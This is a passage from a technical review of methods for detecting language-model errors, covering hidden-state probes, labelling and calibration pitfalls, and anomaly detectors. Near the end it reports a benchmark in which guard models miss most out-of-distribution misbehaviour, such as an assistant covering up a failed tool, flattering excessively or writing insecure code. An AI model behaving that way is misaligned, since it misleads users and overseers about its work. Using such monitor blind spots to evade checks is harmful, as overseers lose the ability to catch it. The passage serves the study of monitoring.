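That figure measures how well the probe predicts whether the model will call its answer correct, not whether the answer is correct. A probe that predicted the model's verdict perfectly, with its threshold set to reproduce that verdict, would miss the same 68% of errors that the verdict misses. For predicting whether the first answer was correct, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74.

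The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, measured by the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N", and at 0.46 with correctness. If the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.46 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. On the same assumption, the verdict's d′ of 1.67 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the signal is useful for detecting errors, though much less accurate than the 0.986 figure implies.

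A second task shows more clearly that a verdict can be easy to read from the hidden states even when it is a poor guide to the truth. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. On the neutral cases, the only ones where the model often revised its answer, it confirmed 55% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones, a d′ of only 0.53. The probe still predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868.

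The main results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Second answers correct | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| Correct answers confirmed | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong answers confirmed | 68% | 50% |
| d′ of the verdict | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Probe's AUROC for the verdict | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Same, among wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.917 |
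| Probe's AUROC for successful correction | 0.614 | 0.679 |

Qwen rejected a larger share of its errors, but also more of its correct answers. Since d′ was nearly the same for both models, they differed mainly in their threshold for outputting "N".

The last row of the table covers predictions of whether the new answer was right when the model changed a wrong answer. Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that the probe succeeded here while a combination of the model's outputs failed, with an AUROC of 0.475 in Gemma. But 0.475 is worse than guessing, so it is fairer to compare the probe's 0.614 with 0.5, and the difference is not large. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of questions and answers reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct, although perhaps on a different selection of questions. The evidence that the model represents which of its errors it can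 fix is therefore weak for trivia. It is stronger for MNLI, where the AUROC was 0.862, but only two other labels remain once the model gives up its first choice.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found an even larger gap between a model's judgment of its answer and the answer's correctness. Gemma 4 31B answered multiple-choice questions and was later prompted to choose between showing each answer to a user and replying "I don't know". A probe at the position just after the answer predicted this later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another, trained at the same position to predict whether the answer was correct, reached only 0.66. At the layer where the first probe did best, the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01), so the signal for standing by an answer was nearly separate from the signal for its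 being correct.

The model's stated confidence also predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Log-probability showed no significant difference between the two. The result for stated confidence also held in most of the combinations that used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

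This gap would appear even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, provided the model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. To test whether confidence contains anything more, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could account for. In the models that do not reason first, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 when the model chose among ten named levels, but did not predict correctness (0.49). The test assumes that log-probability captures most of the information about correctness in stated confidence. That seems reasonable for these models, because log-probability predicted correctness better (AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80) than the named levels did (0.53 to 0.65).

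A second-order signal is not necessarily more accurate than a first-order one. It is partly independent of the choice, so it can conflict with the answer, but the conflict may have little to do with whether the answer is correct. A designer who wants to detect errors should therefore train the probe on whether answers were correct, not on the model's verdicts. Hidden states can still be more informative than the model's self-reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance.

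### Does the model use the signal?

To test whether the model uses the signal at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which damages part of the computation and then restores one piece of it. They removed the information about the particular answer by replacing its tokens in the verification prompt with an average over other questions. On 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at layer 30 alone, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

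Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 fully recovered d′, as did restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35. This order suggests the evaluation starts at the answer, passes through the line break and reaches the point where the model produces its verdict. Restoring two other positions after the line break had no effect, even though probes could predict the verdict there.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced one hidden state with an average and left the rest intact. Replacing the state at the line break changed d′ by at most 0.06, so the model does not need the signal there. Replacing the one at the last answer token lowered d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, replacing both states lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only the answer token's state was replaced. The two positions therefore seem to carry overlapping information, which the model can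 obtain from either. Experiments on Qwen gave similar results, with 70% recovery from the line break and no effect from replacing that position alone.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the restored hidden state carries information about confidence or only about the answer, which the model could then evaluate later. The researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a question where Gemma had reported low confidence and inserted it into one where Gemma had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a smaller effect. The hidden state there therefore carries information about confidence itself, at least for confidence ratings, which the researchers studied instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

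The model also appears to compute this evaluation before anyone asks for it. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues blocked the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer directly, the ratings changed no more than in a control condition. In a shorter prompt, blocking that position from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as in the control condition. Hidden states at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a set of log-probability measures.

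They also intervened at the position that produces the answer's first token. This had no effect on stated confidence, which would be surprising if confidence were only a readout of the signal that chose the answer. The reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results, except that replacing the hidden state at the line break had no visible effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning carried the same information.

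### How far the comparison with error potentials holds

The first argument for an analogy is timing. An error potential follows the action it evaluates, and in Gemma 4 most of the signal likewise appeared only after the model had answered. A probe at the last word of the question predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.94 just after the answer. For predicting whether the answer was correct, the AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.66.

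People also judge their choices better after making them. In Fleming and Daw's model, a person's own action is evidence about the hidden value that produced it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* supports this with two experiments in which people's confidence better distinguished right choices from wrong ones when they had information about their own action.

The two signals are also similar in being partly independent of the process that produces the response. On the comparison account, the error-related negativity depends on information that did not control the movement. In Gemma 3, the probe's score had a correlation of only 0.21 with the log-probability of the answer, and of 0.02 among wrong answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which the mechanism that detects whether a model knows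 about a person or thing seems to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. The paper also notes that a model can use such a mechanism to answer questions about its knowledge without examining its own internal activity, so none of this requires introspection.

Both signals also vary in strength and arise without being requested. Fleming and Daw cite an EEG study by Boldt and Yeung in which the brain activity that marked errors also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, suggests that confidence and error monitoring may follow common principles. The signal in Gemma likewise tracks both the direction and the strength of the verdict.

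The argument against the analogy is that a speller's user has information the speller lacks, whereas a language model judges its answers using only what it learned from the same training that produced them. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the speller chooses a letter from noisy evidence, X_act, and the user, who knows the intended letter, judges the choice from evidence with almost no noise, X_conf. If a language model has learned a popular misconception, it may both give the false answer and judge it correct.

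The two monitors are therefore unreliable for different reasons. The speller user's judgement is nearly always right, but scalp electrodes record it poorly. A program can record every hidden state of a language model exactly and predict the model's verdict almost perfectly, but that verdict is often wrong. Better recording would help the speller considerably, whereas a better probe can help with the model only until it has extracted all the information about correctness in the hidden states.

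Kumaran and colleagues also ran an experiment that put the model in a position closer to a BCI user's. For 1,929 questions, they showed Gemma 3 either its own answer or a wrong one written by GPT-4o, and called both "the candidate's answer". The model accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of unrelated ones. When Gemma 3 replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, the new answer was correct 83 to 89% of the time.

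The model had answered most of these questions correctly, so it usually had the right answer to compare against, much as the user knows the intended letter. Its own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, and each was the answer that greedy decoding favoured. The prompt was worded the same way in every condition, so its wording cannot explain the difference. A model can therefore detect errors well when it has the relevant knowledge, but it often lacks that knowledge when it makes an error itself.

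Some of Gemma 3's mistakes are comparable to slips in the flanker task, where a person knows the right response but presses the wrong key. The model corrected roughly 15% of its wrong answers when asked again, so it could produce the right answer in those cases. Many of its other mistakes are probably more like those of a quiz contestant who sincerely believes a wrong answer and would presumably show no error response until the host announced the result.

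The comparison with error potentials therefore describes reasonably well how the evaluation works, but it is a misleading guide to how many errors a monitor could catch, especially when the error potential is a BCI user's response to a machine. To give a language model a comparable advantage, a designer would have to add an evaluator with information the model lacks, such as a person who knows the answer or a program that can look it up.

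## How probes estimate the chance that an answer is wrong

An error probe turns a hidden state h into a probability with the formula

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h contains about 4,000 numbers, so the probe has about 4,000 weights w and one offset b. To build it, the designer collects answers, labels them right or wrong, chooses a layer and a token position, fits the weights, calibrates the result and tests it on new questions. How the designer collects and labels the answers can affect the reported accuracy more than the choice of classifier does.

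### Collecting and labelling answers

The easiest answers to obtain come from benchmarks that supply a labelled right and wrong answer for each question. The model only reads these answers, but a monitor has to judge answers that the model wrote. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested this difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe trained and tested on the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The main direction that separated those answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers Qwen had generated, no better than guessing. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, in *Do Androids Know They’re Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, likewise found that probes transfer poorly from errors that people edited into a text to errors that a model made.

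The wording of ready-made answers can also reveal their labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. Four put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of the paper's probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

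The model's own answers need new labels. Labeling by hand is slow, so researchers often count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, or ask another language model to judge it. These methods can disagree widely. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions were correct by word overlap and 36.5% were undecided, while a language model judged 54.6% correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, with human labels. Its counts imply that the two disagreed on 24 to 30% of answers, mostly because ROUGE-L accepted answers that people had marked as hallucinations. Language models are better judges, with a typical accuracy of 80 to 90% according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026).

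Random mistakes in the test labels make a probe look worse than it is. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the size of the effect. If a share q of the labels is flipped at random, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 10% of labels flipped, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.82. This assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If only 20% of answers are wrong, mislabelled correct answers make up 31% of the apparent errors, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.77.

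Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If a judge tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe that detects length is scored as correct when it repeats the judge's mistakes. The concern is realistic, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucination labels in HaluEval correlate with answer length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that test labels produced by a language model make detectors that are themselves language models look more accurate than they are. A designer can still train on a judge's labels, but should have people label at least a small test set.

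### Fitting and calibrating the probe

Information about errors is present in many layers. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. Lee and colleagues compared layers in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of ready-made answers. A linear probe at the best layer, which was between the 12th and the 18th, had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Choosing the best layer by its test score would exaggerate the result, so they also ranked the layers using only training data and averaged the probes from the top five. This gave 0.954, so the designer doesn't need to know the best layer in advance.

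A probe's accuracy also depends on the token position it uses, as Orgad and colleagues showed. Some probes use only hidden states from the question, before the model answers, but *DRIFT* (2026) reports higher accuracy from hidden states that include the answer.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training answers, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. Here y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and p is the probe's estimate. Giving a wrong answer a 90% chance of being wrong costs 0.11, while giving it a 10% chance costs 2.30. The penalty, called L2 regularisation, keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training set, as shrinkage does in an EEG decoder. In instruction-tuned versions of the three models, a much stronger penalty raised Lee and colleagues' average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, a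 larger gain than they got from averaging layers.

The resulting probabilities may still be wrong. A common correction, which *LProp* (2026) applies, is to fit a second logistic curve, p = σ(a·s + c), to the probe's scores s on a separate development set. Only a and c are learned. If a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Calibration is especially important when errors are rare and the designer gives them extra weight in training. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer counts three times, a probe with no information about an answer will learn to give it a 50% chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 25%. Calibration may also need to be repeated for a new kind of question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on factual questions still ranked answers usefully on a mathematics test, but its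 probabilities were no longer accurate.

### Do deeper probes do better?

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five probes on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes questions the passage does not answer. LLaMA-2-7B wrote the answers, and another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether the passage supported them. The researchers developed the probes on about 10,000 answers and tested them on 5,000 others. The table shows the test results.

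| Probe | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on the average of all layers and tokens | 0.744 | 0.209 |
| Small network for each layer, with the outputs added | 0.807 | 0.143 |
| Attention across layers at each token, then a transformer | 0.829 | 0.114 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens together | 0.849 | 0.175 |
| Transformer over the tokens in each layer, then over the layers | 0.858 | 0.103 |

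On the development data, most of which was probably used to train it, the simplest probe had the highest AUROC of the five, 0.953, but it ranked last on the new answers in the held-out test. The calibration errors are large, probably in part because training gave hallucinations extra weight.

The study's apparent evidence for complex probes is limited because its simplest probe was a weak baseline. That probe averaged across 32 layers and 96 token positions, including the zeros that filled unused positions after short answers. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test a regularised linear probe at a single well-chosen layer and token. Their comparison therefore shows that averaging across all layers and positions loses information, but it does not show that a transformer is needed to recover it.

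The format of SQuAD 2.0 may also have helped all five probes. When the passage does not contain the answer, the model should say so, and a specific factual claim counts as a hallucination. Part of a probe's score could therefore come from recognising refusals, which are visible in the text without a probe.

Lee and colleagues tested a regularised linear probe and found no advantage in deeper probes. A neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the linear probe's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They also designed twelve more elaborate alternatives, such as tracking how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Eleven of these scored between 0.680 and 0.890, compared with 0.952 for the linear probe, and the twelfth only makes sense for transfer between datasets. The alternatives were designed to test particular hypotheses, so they may be weaker than a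 fully developed method. CLAP, a published method that uses attention across layers, reached 0.928 in the same setting.

### Is the signal a single direction?

Lee and colleagues go further and describe the signal as overwhelmingly dominated by a single "mean shift". This is the difference between the average hidden state for wrong answers and the average for correct ones:

δ = μ_error − μ_correct

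The speller's decoder uses the same difference and multiplies it by the inverse of a covariance matrix. The simplest probe leaves out the matrix and scores each answer by δ · h. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| Discriminant with shrinkage, as in the speller | 0.920 |
| Regularised logistic probe | 0.952 |
| Logistic probe after removing δ | 0.499 |

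The result in the last row follows almost entirely from the algebra, so it isn't strong evidence that one direction contains all the information. Removing δ makes the average hidden state identical for right and wrong answers. A linear probe works by separating those averages, so it would then perform close to chance on any dataset.

In the earlier two-electrode example, δ points along electrode A alone, so a decoder without A would perform at chance. But using electrode B to cancel shared noise raised d′ from 0.40 to 0.67.

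The other directions in a hidden state help in much the same way, and the improvement matters for monitoring. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.834 catches about 39% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one with an AUROC of 0.952 catches about 76%. The evidence therefore supports using a linear probe, but not one based only on the difference between two averages.

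Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to ready-made answers. This limit is needed because, in their pilot with Qwen's own answers, the direction was nearly at right angles to the one for ready-made answers (cosine −0.095). The directions also differed greatly between datasets, which is one reason probes often fail on new tasks.

Some evidence from other settings suggests that more complex probes do little better than simple ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on HaluBench, whose prompts do not contain both answers. A logistic probe on one layer had an average AUROC of 0.879, and one that combined several layers had 0.883. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that leading detectors did no better than supervised linear probes on another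 benchmark, RAGTruth, after correcting for a misleading pattern in the data. A regularised linear probe is therefore a sensible starting point, and a designer should adopt a deeper one only if it does better on the same answers.

### From one answer to a long passage

A generated biography may contain dozens of correct statements and one invented date. A single score for the whole text would not show which statement is wrong, and averaging the hidden states over the passage would weaken any sign of the error.

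*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) applied lightweight probes to long texts from models with up to 405 billion parameters. The method needs only one generated text, whereas the usual alternatives generate many and compare them. This difference matters more for long texts, because each additional sample takes a lot of compute and the program has to match dozens of statements between samples.

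In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to score each token for how likely it was to belong to an invented name, date or citation. They labelled the training tokens by using web search to check the names, dates and citations in generated text. On long texts from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a measure of agreement between samples. Checking only names, dates and citations makes labelling practical because each one occupies definite tokens. But a sentence can be false without containing an invented name, for example if it credits one real scientist with another's discovery.

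### Rivals that need no hidden states

Hidden states are available only to someone who can run the model's code, which excludes most customers of commercial models. Three other kinds of signal come from the model's outputs, and token log-probability takes the least computation.

Getting a model's stated confidence takes only a question, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reply depends on how the question is worded. Models also tend to be overconfident, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better prompts alone do not reliably fix this. P(True), the measure Kadavath and colleagues used, is a related signal.

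Agreement between samples works on the idea that a model that knows the answer will repeat it, while one that is guessing will vary. The program asks the same question several times with random sampling. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. It then calculates

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

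where p(C) is the share of the answers, or of their total probability, in group C. Suppose that ten samples contain seven answers meaning Canberra, two meaning Sydney and one meaning Melbourne. The entropy is 0.80. Dividing by log 10, the largest possible value for ten samples, gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If all ten answers are Sydney, the entropy is 0 and the monitor flags no error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that log-probability could in principle catch some of these cases, because a model may repeat an answer while assigning its wording a low probability. Like entropy, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

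A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state. This avoids repeated sampling and the need for correctness labels, but the probe then predicts disagreement between samples, so even a perfect one would miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

Probes outperform these other methods in some tests but not in others. On HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.91 for a simple probe, 0.60 for P(True), 0.56 for log-probability and 0.54 for a method based on ten samples. However, their text-only control scored 0.77, so wording may explain part of the probe's lead. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, the same probe scored 0.46 and the other three methods scored between 0.52 and 0.55. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions, but did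 about as well as majority voting at choosing the best of several answers.

Studies sometimes compare probes with needlessly weak alternatives. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the agreement score is the share of three samples that match the original answer. It can take only four values, so many answers are tied. A probe trained on thousands of labels also has an advantage over an untrained score, and that advantage comes from the training rather than the hidden states. A fairer comparison would also train a classifier on the output signals.

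One result suggests that probes get some of their information from the text itself. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes a linear probe on the hidden states of a separate observer model, which only reads the passage. The probe outperformed other methods by 5 to 27 points at detecting statements that a source text did not support. Because the observer has no access to the internal activity of the model that wrote the passage, the probe's success cannot depend on an error signal inside that model.

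### What hidden states add

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe improves a monitor that already uses the model's outputs, which the probe's own AUROC does not show. They built a strong monitor that did not use the model's hidden states, then added a probe and compared the results on the same answers.

The study used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each gave about 8,700 responses to the recall task and 1,750 to the multiple-choice task.

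The monitor without hidden states combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a set of generation signals that included log-probabilities and agreement between samples. A separate logistic classifier turned each kind into a score, and another combined the five scores. The monitor with hidden states added the probe's output as a sixth score at this last step, so the probe's thousands of inputs could not outweigh the other signals. That may have happened in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), where adding 16,384 hidden-state numbers directly to 33 output features lowered the AUROC from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793.

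The first four columns of numbers in the table are Li and colleagues' results. The last column is an estimate of the gain if the probe's noise were independent of the other monitor's.

| Model and task | Outputs | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.019 |
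| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.087 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.106 |

The probe was more accurate on the recall task but added less there, partly because the outputs alone already had a nearly perfect AUROC. For Qwen, even an independent probe of the same accuracy would have raised it by less than 0.01.

The other reason is overlap. Suppose that the scores from the outputs separate right from wrong answers by d₁ standard deviations, that the probe's scores separate them by d₂, and that the noise in the two scores has a correlation of ρ. If the scores follow bell curves, the best combination achieves

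d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

When d₂ = ρd₁, this reduces to d₁², so the probe adds nothing, however accurate it is alone. For Qwen's recall task, d₁ is about 3.23 and d₂ about 2.25, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would add nothing if the correlation were 0.69. The last column of the table uses the same formula with ρ = 0. The actual gains are well below that column's values in every row, which suggests that the probe and the outputs share much of their information.

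Differences in AUROC near 1 can understate an improvement, though. An AUROC of 0.9889 means that the monitor misorders 1.11% of pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, and adding the probe reduces this to 0.95%. The share of misordered pairs falls by 14% for both models on recall, and by 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice, so the gains on the two tasks are much more alike than the raw AUROC differences suggest.

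The gain also depends on how thoroughly the first monitor uses the text. In the multiple-choice task, Qwen usually replied with just a letter, while Llama added an explanation. The first monitor originally used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues also gave it the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, while Qwen's barely changed. Removing the log-probabilities and other generation signals made hidden states look more valuable, but only because the first monitor got worse.

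Better probes also did not necessarily add much more. For the recall task, the researchers rewrote each of Qwen's identifiers as a separate statement that the identifier existed, and took the hidden state from that statement. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the outputs rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The recall task is an unusual test of a monitor. A classifier that saw only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which invented identifiers Qwen tends to repeat. Hidden states might add more for identifiers the classifier had not seen in training, but Li and colleagues' data can't show whether they do. In practice, a program could look up each identifier in the catalogue, which is how the researchers labelled the answers.

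The multiple-choice results are more relevant to cases where no such check exists. In those results, the probe alone did better than all five kinds of output information combined, by 0.009 for Qwen and 0.045 for Llama. It used only the hidden state at the answer letter, while the output-based monitor needed several samples of each answer. A probe can therefore be worth using in place of output signals because it needs less computation, even where it adds little to them.

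## How unusual internal states are detected without examples of errors

An error probe learns from labelled mistakes, so it may miss kinds of mistake that nobody has labelled. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured this problem with guard models, which are language models that read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. They trained their own guards on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a 9-billion-parameter guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but on average only 38.8% of conversations showing the excluded kinds. It caught 0.6% of conversations in which an assistant covered up a missing or failed software tool, and none in which the assistant wrote insecure code.

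Labelling more kinds of failure helps only sometimes. When Feng and colleagues added six of the seven excluded kinds to the training data, the guard got better at detecting the remaining kind in some cases, such as hidden tool use, but in most cases its performance changed little.

An anomaly detector needs no labelled failures, but it does need a set of cases that somebody trusts to be normal.

### Surprising text

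The simplest anomaly score is how improbable a language model finds a text. The model can compute a probability for every token it reads, whether or not it wrote the token. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations and used its perplexity on new ones as the anomaly score. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens, and is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. Adding this score to the guard's score raised the share of extremely flattering conversations caught from 49.9% to 58.6%, but did not help detect the tool failures.

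The reason is that perplexity averages over the whole text. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If ten of them instead had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would rise only from 2 to 2.26. If all 500 had a probability of 0.4, it would rise to 2.5. A flattering tone affects many words, while a false statement about a tool may take only a few.

Surprising sentences can also be detected from a model's hidden states. People's EEG dips about 400 milliseconds after a word that makes no sense in its sentence, a response called the N400. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tests for a counterpart in Phi-2, a small language model, with sentences such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". A classifier could reliably distinguish these from sensible sentences only from layer 18 of 32 onwards, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22.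 It used just one number per layer, the average activation, so the hidden states may contain more information than it could detect. It was also trained on labelled sentences, so a monitor without labels needs another way to decide which hidden states are unusual.

### Distance from normal hidden states

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, d, which measures how far a hidden state h lies from the average normal state μ, relative to how much normal states vary:

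d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal states, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The speller's decoder used the same kind of matrix, but it also needed labelled errors.

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 across normal cases, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. If x and y are a state's deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes

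d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

State A deviates from the average by (2, 2) and state B by (2, −2), so both are equally far from it in ordinary distance. But the two numbers in a state usually rise and fall together, so B is far more unusual. Its d² is 40, compared with 4.4 for A. If normal states follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of them have a d² at least as large as A's, and about two in a billion have one at least as large as B's.

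Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so estimating Σ is difficult. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids much of the problem by ignoring correlations between dimensions within a layer. It measures how the state at the end of the prompt changes from each layer to the next, divides each dimension's deviation by its normal standard deviation, and abstains if the combined score is too high. Small shifts therefore count heavily in dimensions that normally vary little. But because the monitor ignores correlations, it would give A and B in the example above the same d² of 8.

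Another option is a one-class support vector machine, one of the baselines in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). It learns a boundary around the normal states, and the designer limits the share of training cases that may fall outside it.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested how well Mahalanobis distance and perplexity could distinguish BBC news articles from those of other sources, using a model trained to summarise BBC articles. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the perplexity of the generated summary had an AUROC of 0.424, so these articles tended to look slightly more normal than the BBC ones. The Mahalanobis distance of the summary's average hidden state had an AUROC of 0.944.

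The distance of the article itself did less well, at 0.651. Ren and colleagues improved it by subtracting the article's distance from a broad sample of web text:

relative d² = d²(from BBC articles) − d²(from web text)

An article that is unusual in general gets a high value for both terms, so the difference between them reflects whether it resembles BBC articles in particular. Using this difference raised the AUROC to 0.828. In a separate test on translation, the relative distance did not distinguish legal texts from the training data (0.389), perhaps because they shared much of their vocabulary with it.

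### Reconstruction error and spread across layers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a hidden state into a few numbers and then rebuilds the state from them. Because it is trained only on normal states, it should rebuild unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original state h and the rebuilt state ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖².

In the two-dimensional example, a linear autoencoder that keeps one number stores a state's position along the line on which the two deviations are equal. It rebuilds A perfectly and B with an error of 8. But it also rebuilds a state at (20, 20) perfectly, although that state's d² is 444. Reconstruction error is therefore better at detecting states that break the usual pattern than extreme states that follow it.

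*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with a second language model. The researchers train this model on harmless text to reproduce the monitored model's hidden states at every layer. It never learns to imitate behaviour that the harmless text does not trigger, so the two models' hidden states should differ greatly when such behaviour occurs. Training takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction tuning and requires no labels.

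Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how much a token's hidden state varies from layer to layer. To compute one measure, circular variance, they scale each layer's hidden state to length 1, average the results, and subtract the length of the average from 1. Two layers whose states point the same way give 0, states at right angles give 0.29, and states in opposite directions give 1. A second measure, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, captures the volume over which the states spread. This second measure jumped at the word "Portugal" in the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country".

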